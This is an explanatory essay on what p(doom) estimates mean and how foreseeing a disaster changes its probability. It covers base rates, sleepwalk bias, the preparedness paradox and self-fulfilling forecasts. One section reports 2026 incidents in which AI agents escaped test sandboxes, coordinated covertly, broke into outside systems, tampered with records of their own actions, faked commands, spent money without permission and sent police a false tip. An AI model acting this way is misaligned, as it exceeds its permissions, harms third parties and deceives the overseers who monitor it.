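# Foreseeability of catastrophic incidents and the reliability of probability-of-doom estimates

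## What does a probability of doom claim?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its own future. The term comes from online discussion among people who worry about advanced AI, and since 2023 company heads, scientists and journalists have used it too. Their estimates differ enormously. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, says 10–20%, but adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear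 Holocaust".

A probability of doom, or p(doom), expresses a degree of belief. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, from the volunteer project AISafety.info, compares it to a spectator's view of a sports match. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning would regard odds of 4 to 1 against it as fair, even if the two sides have never met. A p(doom) of 20% is the same sort of judgment, and it does not imply that doom followed in 20% of past cases or that a formal model produced the figure. People use numbers because they can describe their views in the same words and still disagree widely. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI, but when an interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, she answered that it was more like 15%.

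### Outcome, time limit and prevention

An estimate of "20%" still leaves much unspecified, starting with which event it refers to. *Disambiguating Doom*, a post from about 2010 on the discussion site LessWrong, listed five different events that could be called doom. A war could kill billions but leave survivors who rebuild, while a permanent dystopia could ruin the future without killing everyone. Participants in forecasting studies often estimate the probability of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 10% of people alive, or about 800 million today. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use a looser threshold, which requires about 10% of the world's people to be affected rather than killed, and reserve "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

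A person's p(doom) can double depending on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), published separate probabilities for different outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Any of the three could be reported as his p(doom). The 20% consists of 11% for deaths through a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for a takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other wrong turns, such as a permanent dystopia.

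The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids this problem by defining his term at the start. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. His arithmetic depends on that definition. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is a thousandth of the world's population, so it assumes an outcome in which everyone dies. The same calculation would not work for "permanent loss of control", which has no such death toll.

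People who don't define "doom" can agree about what will probably happen while believing that they disagree. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, asked others to drop the term partly for this reason, and a reader illustrated the problem with an imaginary conversation in a comment. Alice reports a p(doom) of 90% because she thinks humans will very probably lose power over their future. Bob reports 5% because he counts only extinction, and he concludes that building AI is worth the risk. But Bob also thinks the loss of power is 95% likely, and he accepts it. Their forecasts hardly differ, and they actually disagree about whether a disempowered humanity counts as a disaster, which neither number shows. Elon Musk may hold Bob's view, since according to another LessWrong post, *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, he considers permanent loss of control without extinction a good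 outcome.

Time limits vary just as much. King lists versions of p(doom) that cover 5–10 years and others that cover 80–200, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no limit. A constant risk of 10% per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100, while a 10% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1.4% per decade. Christiano counts time from when somebody builds powerful AI, so his figures have no calendar date.

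That last feature makes his numbers conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some stated condition holds. Many people quote p(doom) assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* wanted to split the term into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. Someone who puts each at 50%, and sees no danger without AGI, has an overall p(doom) of 25% but might quote either 50% or 25%.

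Speakers also rarely say whether they have allowed for prevention. Suppose someone thinks that AI will cause an existential catastrophe with 40% probability if nobody acts, and with 5% probability if governments impose strict controls, and thinks there is an 80% chance that they will. Her overall probability is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

She can truthfully say 40%, 12% or 5%. The 40% is a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. The 12% is an all-things-considered forecast, which already accounts for what people will do to prevent the event. The 5% is a conditional forecast that assumes one particular policy. A calm person's low estimate may therefore assume that many people will be alarmed enough to act. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made this point about optimistic forecasts, some of which must assume that governments will ban or curb the technology.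 Anyone who concludes from such a forecast that regulation is unnecessary is discarding one of the assumptions that made it low.

### From a blog comment to the news

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a LessWrong comment of May 2009. He meant the end of the world in general. He complained that people consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected they did so because frightening numbers attract attention. The term remained what Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls an inside joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and famous researchers, including Hinton, began to warn the public about AI.

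It reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, announced his resignation on the social network X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no percentage, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and added one: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, arising once AI systems can improve themselves. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints both men's posts at length, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Mint's *How would AI actually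 kill us all?* attribute the two statements in the same way. Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Other reports misstated the estimate. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon and shortens the time limit, although the article credits Hubinger. The French-language Canadian paper L'Express also attributes the claim of 10% within ten years to Coxon. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) runs an accurate agency report under a summary that attributes the estimate to Anthropic, but Hubinger was stating a personal view, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explains. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* gives the chance as "under 10%", the opposite of what Hubinger wrote. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the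 extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the 10% chance a deadline of 2030. A decade from September 2026 ends in 2036, so the earlier date puts the same risk into about four years.

Hubinger's sentence is more complete than most because it names an outcome (all humans dead) and a time limit. But "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, which could mean 11% or 80%, and the post does not make clear whether the figure allows for the kind of coordinated slowdown that Coxon was calling for. Samuel Marks, a third Anthropic researcher, backed Coxon but was less specific. In the post that TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes, he referred to "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years, and gave no probability.

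Some critics thought Hubinger should not have given a probability either. Gold (2026) argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the chance of rain or of dying in a plane crash, for which forecasters have decades or centuries of data.

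### Where probabilities come from

A car insurer that wants to know how likely a new customer is to crash next year looks at past customers. If 5,000 out of 100,000 comparable drivers crashed in a year, the base rate is 5%. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. That set is called the reference class, and the insurer has to choose it. If the customer is a 19-year-old who lives in a village, and 12% of teenage drivers crash in a year but only 3% of village drivers do, he belongs to both groups, and neither figure is simply his probability of crashing. An insurer with enough records can count teenage village drivers separately, but one with few records has to use judgement.

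The method was in use by 1662, when, according to Cosmos Institute, the London merchant John Graunt went through parish death records and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

Graunt's probability is a frequency, calculated by counting cases. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count. The AISafety.info explainer mentions widening the reference class to include the extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death, but advises treating the resulting base rates cautiously. P(doom) is instead a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Philosophers and forecasters dispute how much a credence about a one-off event can mean.

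Such a credence is hard even to measure. The usual test is a bet, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Prizes for accurate forecasts fail too, because someone who always answers 0%, whatever they believe, will have the best score in any future where people survive to compare scores. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* avoids this problem with a thought experiment. A genie offers to replace the world's actual prospects with one spin of a wheel, which dooms the world with probability *p* and saves it otherwise. A worried person will accept when *p* is tiny, and almost nobody will when *p* is close to 1. The value at which a person stops accepting is that person's p(doom). LeCun would refuse unless *p* were almost zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would accept even if the wheel gave the world only a very small chance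 of survival.

The wheel shows what a person believes, but not whether the belief is accurate. The standard check for ordinary forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days. If it rains on about 30 of them, she is well calibrated; if it rains on 60, her probabilities are too low. A single wet day doesn't show that she was wrong, because a 30% forecast allows for rain. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, she could forecast 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked for calibration because there are no repeated cases to count, so the most anyone can check is the same person's record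 on other questions.

A probability can reflect chance or ignorance. Before a coin toss, a 50% probability of heads reflects chance, or aleatory uncertainty, and no ordinary study of the coin will improve the estimate. After the toss, while the coin is covered, the right probability is still 50%, but it now reflects ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and looking at the coin would change it to 0% or 100%. Much of the uncertainty behind a p(doom) is epistemic. Nobody knows how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers, though the question may well have a definite answer. Two informed people can therefore hold very different credences without either making an arithmetic error, and one piece of evidence could change both substantially. Estimates also sometimes change without new evidence. The AISafety.info explainer concedes that people's numbers fluctuate with whatever they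 happen to be thinking about.

A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, but people can act on a p(doom), so the comparison with the weather raises the question of how foreseeing a disaster affects its probability. The comparison with car insurance raises the question of whether any set of past cases resembles advanced AI closely enough to supply a base rate. If none does, a further question is whether figures like Hubinger's 10% and Yampolskiy's 99.99% mean enough to guide a decision.

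## Does foreseeing a disaster make it less likely?

Foreseeing a disaster makes it less likely only if somebody acts on the warning and the action works. Somebody must identify the hazard in time, and often a different person has to act on it.

Suppose a hazard has a 20% chance of arising. If it arises and nobody has prepared, it causes a catastrophe half the time. If people have prepared, it does so 5% of the time. When people prepare in 80% of cases, the risk of catastrophe is

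0.2 × (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%) = 2.8%.

When they prepare in only 30% of cases, it is

0.2 × (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50%) = 7.3%.

The risk would be 10% with no preparation and 1% if preparation were certain. Two forecasters could agree completely about the hazard and still give estimates that differ by a factor of 2.6, because one thinks other people are more likely to prepare. Some of the disagreement about p(doom) may have the same cause.

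Preparation requires both a warning and a response, and in this example the response matters more. Suppose someone identifies the hazard in time in 90% of cases but people act on only a third of the warnings, so that preparation happens in 30% of cases. Perfect foresight would reduce the risk only from 7.3% to 7.0%, while doubling the share of warnings that people act on would reduce it to 4.6%.

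The example also shows how studying only past disasters can mislead people about risk. In 1,000 cases, people prepare 80% of the time and the hazard arises 200 times, 160 with preparation and 40 without. The 160 prepared cases produce 8 catastrophes and the 40 unprepared cases produce 20. So about 71% of the catastrophes (20 out of 28) strike the unprepared, who were a fifth of those exposed. A historian who studied only the 28 disasters would conclude that people usually fail to prepare, although in this example they usually do.

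### Sleepwalk bias and Adams's law

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. He called this sleepwalk bias, because the forecasts assume that humanity will sleepwalk into trouble. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, predictions that the world would run short of resources, and the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000.

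He proposed two causes. The first is that extending a trend into the future is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people blur the distinction between warnings and all-things-considered forecasts, some of them perhaps on purpose. A warning has little effect when everyone knows that somebody will act, so a flat prediction of disaster may prompt more action, and that action may make the prediction false.

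Schubert concluded that if the people who study existential risk share this bias, that is one reason to be somewhat less worried than they are. But they have thought about the subject for a long time and may have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also thought it would be dangerous to relax because of this argument, since an optimistic forecast can defeat itself as easily as a pessimistic one.

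Readers replied with disasters that people did sleepwalk into, such as the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008, and Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't easily observe it, or can't tell whether it will happen at all. He put the financial crisis here, and possibly AGI.
- People can see it, but it doesn't feel urgent enough, especially to voters, to displace their immediate concerns. His example is climate change.
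- The people who would have to act are in conflict, or each would rather leave the cost to the others.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than they first thought.

Where none of these holds, people will probably act. Schubert guessed that forecasters don't vary their expectations enough between the two kinds of situation. If he is right, they sometimes expect too little sleepwalking, though he believed they more often expect too much.

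A reader commenting on Schubert's post quoted a much stronger claim by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*. Adams's "law of slow-moving disasters" holds that humanity finds a way to avoid every slow disaster it can see coming. His examples were the famine that Thomas Malthus is supposed to have predicted, global nuclear war, the exhaustion of oil and the collapse of the US economy under its debts. Other readers disputed them. Malthus had said that food would run out if the population grew without limit, and it has not grown that way. The peaceful end of the Soviet Union surprised nearly everyone, so it is an odd example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it.

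Schubert answered that his claim was different. Adams was making an all-things-considered forecast about slow disasters, which one clear exception refutes. Schubert was describing a bias in the average forecast, which is compatible with many real disasters. His claim is safer than Adams's but harder to test, because a proper test would need a representative sample of past predictions, including forgotten ones. Schubert offered only a handful of examples. Sleepwalk bias is a plausible hypothesis, but nobody can yet say how many percentage points to subtract from a p(doom) estimate to correct for it.

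### Warnings that people heeded and warnings they ignored

All four steps worked for the ozone layer. In the 1980s scientists warned that industrial chemicals were destroying it and that skin cancer would increase. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals. Few of Schubert's conditions applied. A limited number of companies made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes.

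Ozone loss, however, emerged fairly rapidly, as did acid rain, according to *Blindsided by Change* (Olson and Rejeski, 2017). Olson and Rejeski write that most environmental problems, including nearly all the most serious ones, such as climate change and the extinction of species, build up through small changes that people hardly notice. An earlier report from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives some reasons why governments neglect such problems. US political appointees stay in their posts for about two years on average, and journalists pay little attention until slow damage reaches a tipping point and kills people. Adams's law takes account of the extra time people have to act on a slow threat, but not of their having less reason to act today.

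Overfishing also counts against the law. Fishing crews and scientists could see stocks shrinking, often for years. But each crew keeps the fish it catches while all the crews share the loss, so a crew that cuts its catch alone loses income and saves few fish. A defender of the law could reply that people didn't really see the disaster coming, or that it isn't over yet. Readers of Schubert's post argued over these same points about climate change. With enough such replies, no event could refute the law, and it would be useless for forecasting.

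People still disagree about whether preparation prevented a disaster from the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. Schubert counts this as an averted danger. Sceptics answer that countries that spent far less also had few failures, which suggests the danger was small to begin with.

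Many people heard warnings of a pandemic before Covid-19, but few acted on them. Gardner (2020), in *Why Were We Not Prepared?*, lists the earlier outbreaks of SARS (which killed 774 people in 2003), H1N1, MERS and Ebola, and a 2006 Canadian government report with a scenario very like the real one. The club that runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament was one of the few to act. It added pandemics to its insurance after SARS, and the policy covered the cancellation in 2020. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, describe a 2015 study in which Dennis and his team warned New Zealand's businesses that a pandemic could break their supply chains and recommended low-cost precautions. Neither the government nor the companies made noticeable changes. In the United States, where more than a million people died of Covid-19, the national stockpile of protective equipment was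 severely inadequate, according to work by the economist Alex Tabarrok quoted in Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025).

Gardner also describes how, in the mid-1990s, American authorities received reports that terrorists planned to hijack airliners and crash them into buildings. Aviation safety experts recommended that airlines reinforce the cockpit doors and keep them locked in flight. The airlines objected because heavier doors would make planes burn slightly more fuel, and politicians who took donations from them agreed. The change came in October 2001, a month after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon.

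In both stories somebody had identified the hazard, and the failure came at the next step. The useful precautions didn't depend on knowing the details of the event. Gardner says the pandemic threat was vague because no one could tell when or where a virus would emerge or what form it would take, but Wimbledon's insurers could cover a pandemic without knowing which virus would cause it. A locked door likewise works whatever the date. A disaster can be highly foreseeable, in the sense that people know enough to act, even when nobody can forecast the event itself.

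People failed to act partly because ignoring a rare threat usually leaves them better off. Gardner gives the example of a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year. Somebody who skips the insurance or the stockpile saves money in 99 years out of 100. A politician with a four-year term has about a 96% chance of leaving office before the disaster strikes, although the chance of at least one in a century is 63%. Tabarrok explains the pandemic failures similarly. In the abstract he posted on Marginal Revolution as *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), he blames short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame, and doubts that better leaders would have prevented the disaster.

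Several of the successes came only after something had gone wrong. Wimbledon changed its policy after SARS, and the airlines changed their doors after the September 2001 attacks. Day and Dennis add the example of Toyota, which lost parts suppliers in the 2011 Fukushima earthquake and then required suppliers to hold up to six months' stock of computer chips. During the chip shortage in the first half of 2021, Toyota ran at 92% of capacity while Ford and General Motors ran at 60%. Gardner warns that as memories fade, people let the insurance lapse and the stockpiles expire.

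### When successful prevention looks like a false alarm

The preparedness paradox is that when preparation prevents a disaster, people may conclude there was never much danger. (Day and Dennis instead use "paradox of preparedness" for leaders' tendency to ignore credible warnings whose timing is uncertain.) Similarly, Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but they would have given him little credit for missing it. One critic of Tabarrok's paper cited the ozone warnings as an exaggerated scare because the predicted wave of skin cancer never came.

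The paradox weakens later preparation. Voters reward politicians for handling emergencies but hardly notice the ones politicians prevent, so politicians plan more for response than for prevention. Tabarrok quotes the UK's official Covid inquiry, which found that British planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease rather than on stopping its spread.

Preparation also distorts the evidence people use to estimate risk. In the 1,000 cases above, people had prepared in 160 of the 200 where the hazard arose, and 152 of those 160 ended without catastrophe. Without preparation, 80 of the 160 would have ended in catastrophe, so preparation prevented 72. The other 80 would have ended safely anyway. An onlooker sees 152 alarms with no catastrophe and can't tell which 72 were safe because people prepared. An analyst who only counts disasters will put the risk at 2.8% and may advise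 everyone that preparing is a waste of money. If people then prepare in only 30% of cases, the risk rises to 7.3%, an increase the analyst could not have predicted from that data.

Someone who raises a false alarm can exploit the same ambiguity. In 80 of the 152 quiet cases the hazard would have done no harm, yet whoever warned of it can still claim to have prevented a disaster. So when people prepare after a warning and no disaster follows, that is weak evidence for or against the warning, unless someone can find out separately what would have happened without the preparation. For ozone, chemists could measure how the chemicals attacked the layer. For Y2K, people could compare those who had repaired their software with those who hadn't, and the results support the sceptics' case. Critics of p(doom) who list earlier predictions of doom that never came true, and defenders who reply that the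 warnings worked, both need this kind of evidence for each prediction.

### Was anyone ready for the AI incidents of 2026?

Some features of AI should help people foresee trouble. Well-known researchers have warned publicly about its dangers for years. Capabilities have grown from one model to the next, so researchers can study weaker systems before stronger ones exist. Weaker systems can also fail in small ways first, and their makers can learn from those failures.

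Other features of AI development match Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking. Progress may be too fast for laws and institutions to keep up. A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss while its rivals carry on, like a fishing crew that limits its own catch. AI also poses two difficulties that ozone depletion didn't. A capable system might conceal what it is doing from the people monitoring it. And if the first full-scale failure is an existential catastrophe, nobody will be able to add safeguards afterwards, as airlines did with cockpit doors.

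This process was visible on a small scale in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the chronology. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board to communicate with one another and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or grasp what it meant. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

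That announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

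More cases came out in the autumn. OpenAI had known that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki, but kept quiet until Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the behaviour resembled cases it had already shared and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such things (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By mid-October it had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, which it had found or disclosed months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic admitted that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (for the dates, see Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The police had filtered the tip out as spam, but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

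| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | from April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | from mid-May | some weeks before the press report | early September | Engadget |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | early signs in late May, break-in from about 10 July | 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI |
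| OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | October | Forlini |
| Claude model sends a false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Search Engine Journal |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | by 16 October | by 16 October | Forlini |

The delay was often two or three months. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach* describes one case from October 2025 that OpenAI included in a batch of reports the following September. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports OpenAI's admission that it had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report, which explains part of the delay. The October incident came to light within ten days, but that may not mean detection has improved. A list drawn up on 16 October can't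 include any October incident that will take three months to find, so the most recent entries will always seem to have been found quickly. For similar reasons, the list can't show how common such failures are.

People had predicted failures of this kind. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025 about an AI company losing control of a system. The institute concluded that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published a list of behaviours to watch for, including deception and acquiring resources without permission. The summer's incidents reached level 2 on the institute's own scale, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the break-in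 was a textbook example of what the scenario *AI 2027* had described, in which companies train agents to succeed at tasks and the agents pursue success in ways nobody intended. He thinks many people dismiss an event as "speculative" until it happens. Alexander helped write the scenario, so he is judging his own prediction, but it was public before the break-in.

The details still surprised specialists. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, was one of the outside investigators OpenAI allowed to examine the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had each broken out separately. She found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Some had also tampered with records of their own actions. In about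 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

So forecasters had identified the type of failure but missed its scale. As with the cockpit doors, the precautions didn't depend on the missing details. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions behind the summer's incidents: the companies or testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, and ran it on much of its other work but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

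An optimist can point to the response. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", paused part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards, at what it described as significant cost. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In October the US government began to require AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. Members of Congress proposed bills that would require companies to report critical incidents and to be able to shut their systems down quickly, though Alexander cautioned that it was too soon to credit the break-in for them. METR, which has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving, wants independent researchers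 to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The harm was limited and visible, and people reacted within weeks, roughly as Schubert would have expected.

A pessimist can answer that the companies had the warning and the remedy beforehand but didn't use them. The response also depended on luck, since Hugging Face had good defences and spotted the intruder itself, and Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had gone public. Cotra doubts the next warning will be as clear. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated grader, and she thinks they could have hidden far better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. She expects that by early 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to sustain their own covert operation inside an AI company, and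 she isn't sure another warning this clear will come before it is too late.

The evidence from 2026 supports pessimism about whether people prepare before the first failure, but optimism about whether they fix problems afterward. Airlines and car makers also learned by fixing problems after failures, and this can keep the risk from AI low as long as the failures stay small and somebody notices them. A low p(doom) based on the expectation that people will respond in time depends on both conditions, and the altered transcripts are a reason to doubt that failures will be noticed.

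## Can a forecast be right if it changes what it forecasts?

The philosopher Toby Ord, unusually, has said whether his estimates are warnings or all-things-considered forecasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and 1 in 6 from all causes. He wrote that these figures already allow for "substantial efforts" to reduce the risks, and that they would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at current levels. He compared the situation to a game of Russian roulette in which humanity was heading for two bullets in the gun, but he thought it would remove one before pulling the trigger.

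Two bullets in six chambers is a risk of 33%, so Ord apparently expected the response to halve the total risk. His wording doesn't support a more exact reading, because he introduced the comparison with "perhaps one could say", applied it to all the risks together, and gave no business-as-usual figure for AI. Doubling his 1 in 10 for AI to get 1 in 5 is therefore a guess. He also didn't say how likely people are to respond, so the halving could reflect an even chance of eliminating the risk or near certainty of removing about half of it.

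A reader who sees the 1 in 10 without that passage may take it for a warning and assume that serious effort would bring the risk below 10%, but Ord has already counted that effort. A reader who also knows about sleepwalk bias may lower the figure again and count the effort twice. The figure is not a reason to relax either, since it is that low only if people do the work. The Substack post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives a football example, in which Mohamed Salah still tries to score even though forecasters usually expect Liverpool to win.

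Even Ord's summaries can omit the assumption. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he puts the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about 1 in 6. A listener couldn't tell from that sentence whether he had allowed for a response to the risk.

The assumption also affects how the estimate should change over time. If a forecast already includes an expected response, it should change only if the response turns out better or worse than the forecaster expected. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed what had happened since he finished the book. Governments had started to take AI risk seriously, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on it at Bletchley in England. Meanwhile, the world's largest companies had begun racing each other. He judged the picture for AI mixed overall and said none of his figures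 had changed much.

Ord also uses climate change to separate two reasons why an estimate might fall. Countries have reduced the danger by keeping their emissions well below the worst path that climate scientists had considered. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. They learned that the extremes were less likely than they had feared, though the climate's sensitivity itself had not changed. A fall in someone's p(doom) could likewise mean that people are responding well or that AI is turning out easier to control.

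Responses are hard to predict, too. Ord wrote in the book that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. During Covid-19 the unity lasted a few months, and British and American spending on defences against the next pandemic disappointed him. But vaccines arrived within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years.

Ord wanted his book to encourage the response he had assumed in his figures, and a British prime minister quoted it in a speech to the United Nations. If publishing "1 in 10" makes people act, the estimate has to account for the effect of publishing it.

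### Finding the number that comes true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and one by Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect anything because nobody hears them, from public ones. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if the forecaster allows for people's reaction to it.

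Let *p* be the published probability of a catastrophe, and let R(*p*) be the true probability once people have reacted to *p*. A correct public forecast is a *p* for which R(*p*) = *p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose that

R(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.5*p*

for any *p* up to 60%, where the risk reaches zero. The risk is 30% if the published figure alarms nobody, and each percentage point in that figure removes half a point of risk. A forecaster who works out the 30% in private and then publishes it will be wrong, because people respond and the risk drops to 15%. If she publishes 15% instead, people are less alarmed and the risk is 22.5%. Setting *p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p* gives 1.5*p* = 0.30, so *p* is 20%, and no other figure comes true.

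Simon's argument that such a figure must exist can be shown on a graph with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the true probability on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal. The curve for R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. As long as R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the risk jump, the curve must touch the diagonal at least once, and the forecast is correct wherever it does.

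The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but to find it, a forecaster has to know how strongly people would react to forecasts she hasn't published yet. Trial and error would work in the example. If she starts at 30% and then keeps publishing the risk that resulted from her previous forecast, her next forecasts are 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and each miss is half the size of the one before. But suppose people react three times as strongly, so that R(*p*) = 0.50 − 1.5*p*, or zero where that would be negative. The correct forecast is still 20%, but her forecasts now go from 30% to 5%, 42.5% and 0%, then alternate between 50% and 0% forever. In either case, she would need to measure the true risk after each attempt, which nobody can do for an existential catastrophe.

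There can also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if they expect one. Given how the paper assumes readers respond, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The bank's customers would much prefer the newspaper to print 10%, but a newspaper that aims only to be accurate has no reason to do so.

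### Why a forecaster might exaggerate

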